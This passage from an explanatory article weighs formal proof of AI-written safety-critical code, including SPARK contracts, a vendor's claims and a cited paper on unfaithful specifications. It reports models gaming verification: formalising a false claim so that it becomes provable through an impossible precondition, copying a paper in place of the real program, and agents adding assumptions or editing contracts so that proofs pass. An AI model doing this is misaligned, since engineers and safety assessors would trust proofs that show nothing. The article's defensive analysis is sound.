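AdaCore has turned this view into a product, GNAT Foundry. Its November 2026 post, *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, describes the product as combining AI code generation, SPARK proof and requirements, and claims that it "proves every line". This is a vendor's description, not an evaluation. It is also unclear from the slogan what the tool proves about each line. SPARK can prove that a line never causes an overflow or reads outside an array, or that a function meets a full functional contract. Code with only the first kind of proof can still calculate the wrong airspeed.

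*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues the opposing view, that proof moves the difficulty into the specification. The paper was written on behalf of a company that sells verification services, but its examples are good. In one, a model asked to formally describe Etcd, a widely used database, instead essentially reproduced the description in a published paper on the algorithm Etcd uses. This description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on whether they matched the real program.

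Models can also change a statement so that it becomes provable. Tolmach and Klaus describe a model that had to formalise a deliberately wrong claim, that if 3^x = 5 then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45. The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so any conclusion follows from that condition. A contract with an impossible precondition would be just as easy to prove, and the proof would provide no evidence that the code works.

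In another study they cite, an agent got 89.5% of its formal statements of graduate-level mathematics to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Using a second model as a judge doesn't fully solve the problem either, since models judging AI-written program specifications missed a quarter of the bad ones.

The disagreement is partly about whether a specification is easier to check than the code. For properties like "never crashes" or "decompression restores the original", the specification is much easier to check, because a few lines cover a whole library. For control software, it may be no easier. The complete contract for `limit` repeats the function, and the Scania contracts are three times as long as the code. If reviewers can't keep up with the code an agent writes, they may not be able to keep up with its contracts either.

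The opposing view seems right for most safety-critical software, but it isn't a reason to avoid proof. Once a second engineer has approved a contract, an agent can rewrite the code any number of times, and no one has to re-check by hand that the code still meets the contract. The agent must not be able to edit the contract or add assumptions that make the proof succeed.

Engineers can test contracts too. They can write deliberately wrong functions, such as the one that always returns `lo`, and check whether they fail the contract. They can also run the contracts as checks during ordinary tests, as Embedded Computing Design's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* suggests for SPARK. A test whose expected results come from the written requirements can then expose a contract that doesn't match those requirements.

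### Which gaps does proof close?

| Gap that passing tests leave | What proof does about it |
|---|---|
| Inputs that nobody tried | Closes it, for every property in the contract |
| A required condition missing from the code | Closes it, if the contract includes the condition |
| Expected results copied from faulty code | Leaves it open if the contract also came from the code |
| Behaviour that nobody requested | Closes part of it: the proof fails if the behaviour contradicts the contract, but extra calls can remain |
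| Compiler mistakes and added instructions | Closes it only if the proof covers the object code |
| Missed deadlines and stack overflow | Leaves it to timing and stack analysis |
| An unsafe requirement | Leaves it open |

For the original airspeed function, a contract based on R1 would require it to return the mean of two valid readings when they differ by at most 10 knots. The prover would find that the code returns 400 when both sensors read 430, so the limit would fail verification without anyone thinking of a high-speed test. The heap allocation would probably fail verification too, because `calloc` can return a null pointer and the prover couldn't show that the next read is safe. If the contract required every caller to pass valid pointers, the prover could show that the null-pointer check never triggers.

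A proof attempt would reveal the NaN problem only if the contract or the prover's settings required finite numbers. For R3 to make sense at power-up, whoever writes the contract has to give the "last output" an initial value. An engineer might stop to ask the safety assessors, but an agent that wrote both the contract and the code could choose zero, and the proof would succeed.
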